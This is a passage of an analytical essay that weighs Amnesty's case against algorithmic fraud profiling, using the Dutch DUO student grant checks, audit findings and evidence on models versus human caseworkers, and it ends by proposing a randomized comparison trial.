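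One of Amnesty's examples both supports and weakens its case. DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, used age, type of education and distance from the parents' home to choose which students to check for misuse of a grant for those living away from home. Checks based on the profile found misuse or incorrect claims 28 to 39 per cent of the time, compared with 3.6 to 3.8 per cent for random checks. Amnesty objects that the profile was still wrong more than six times out of ten, although it was wrong much less often than random checks.

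Suppose the profile is right 30 per cent of the time, 3.75 per cent of all students misuse the grant, and a fifth of students belong to a minority that misuses it no more often than others.

| | Checks | Misuse found | Honest students checked | Honest minority students checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | 100 | 30 | 70 | At most 70 |
| Random, same number of checks | 100 | About 4 | About 96 | About 19 |
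| Random, same amount of misuse found | 800 | 30 | 770 | 154 |

Random selection may spare many minority students if the agency makes 100 checks with either method, but if it insists on finding 30 cases, random selection leads to more needless checks on minority students than even a profile that wrongly flags only minority students. The case for random selection therefore depends on accepting that the agency will find less misuse. Amnesty accepts this, arguing that human rights law requires states to guarantee equality even if it costs more. It could add that being singled out because of one's group is worse than being picked at random.

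Selecting students by their birthday would find no more cases of a rare offence than random checks would, so Amnesty is wrong to claim that almost any targeted selection would find more. DUO's higher success rate is some evidence that the profile contained useful information, although inspectors may also have looked harder at students the profile had flagged.

A criterion can predict misuse and still be unacceptable. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit, tested DUO's three criteria on random samples. It found no statistical support for using age or type of education. Distance from the parents' home did predict misuse, but it was so closely linked to migration background that the auditors rejected it too. Amnesty distrusts this kind of testing because it can make a mere correlation look like a justification, though here the results counted against the whole profile.

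In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, Weerts says she agrees with Amnesty "to some extent", but thinks organisations should be able to use profiling in some cases if they do it properly. Doing it properly is expensive, and she suggests that the money may be better spent on preventing fraud. For example, if people in one group often submit the wrong documents, an agency can explain the rules to them more clearly instead of investigating them more often.

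### What replaces the model?

Unless a government selects people at random, abandoning a model leaves the choice to staff, who may be biased too. Amsterdam found bias among its caseworkers. Weerts reports that DUO staff selected students with a non-European migration background by hand for home visits six times as often as other students. This figure may not reflect the staff's judgement alone, since DUO also used the profile.

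The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg, the economists Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argue that models can make discrimination easier to detect. A recruiter may not know why she rejected someone, but an auditor can run paired tests on a model and examine its training data and the outcome it was trained to predict. If the auditor finds a fault, the organisation can correct one model instead of retraining hundreds of people. Narayanan agrees that bias is easier to measure in a central automated system than in scattered human decisions.

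This advantage exists only if the organisation keeps the records and lets someone inspect them, and few organisations do this voluntarily. A central model also applies the same bias to everyone, whereas the biases of different caseworkers may partly cancel out.

There is some evidence that models can narrow gaps between groups. In a 2018 study that Narayanan quotes, Kleinberg and colleagues simulated what would happen if a model decided which defendants to jail before trial. Compared with judges' actual decisions, the model could reduce crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9 per cent fewer people without more crime. It could reduce racial disparities at the same time. These results assume that judges follow the model, but in practice judges often don't follow such models.

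Other evidence favours some human judgement. In Allegheny County, child protection workers apparently kept the racial gap in investigations smaller than it would have been if the score alone had decided. Narayanan also cites a study in which 10 per cent of judges outperformed an algorithm's predictions when they overrode it, apparently because they had information it lacked. So whether to rely on people or an algorithm may depend on which people would make the decisions.

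### What each side would have to show

Narayanan would need evidence that bias audits divert attention from whether tools work, since vendors might have kept their validity data private even without the audits. He concedes that it is hard to test whether small improvements delay larger reforms. Amnesty has documented many failures. But to justify a permanent ban on the grounds it gives, it would have to show that even a well-designed profile can't avoid these failures, and that random selection or human judgement does less harm.

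Anyone who wants to use a particular model would have to show that it predicts what matters, that groups fare more equally than under the process it replaces, and that people can get wrong decisions reversed. They cannot show all of this with past records and simulations.

A welfare agency could test these claims directly. For a year, it could randomly assign applications to a model, caseworkers or a lottery to choose whom to investigate. It would count the errors found, the honest people investigated in each group and the appeals they won. Comparing the model and the caseworkers with the lottery would show whether either does better than chance.
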